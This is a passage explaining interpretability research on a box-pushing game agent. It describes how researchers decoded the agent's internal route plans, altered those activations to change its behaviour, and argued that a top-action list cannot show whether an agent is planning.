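Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop while the agent processed a position. The agent extended some routes forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one example, it started with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one.

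These routes could have been a by-product of the agent's calculations, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations that represented them. They report that the changes led the agent to form and carry out different plans. This is stronger evidence than the decoded routes alone because it shows that the routes influence what the agent does.

A top-action list for this agent would contain only up, down, left and right. "Left" might come first because the agent is walking around a box to push it toward a target ten moves later, or because it is following a simple habit near walls, and the list would look the same either way. Yau and colleagues' proof that values alone don't reveal the expected future applies here too. Simulating the agent's next moves would show the route it takes, but not that it had represented the route before setting out.
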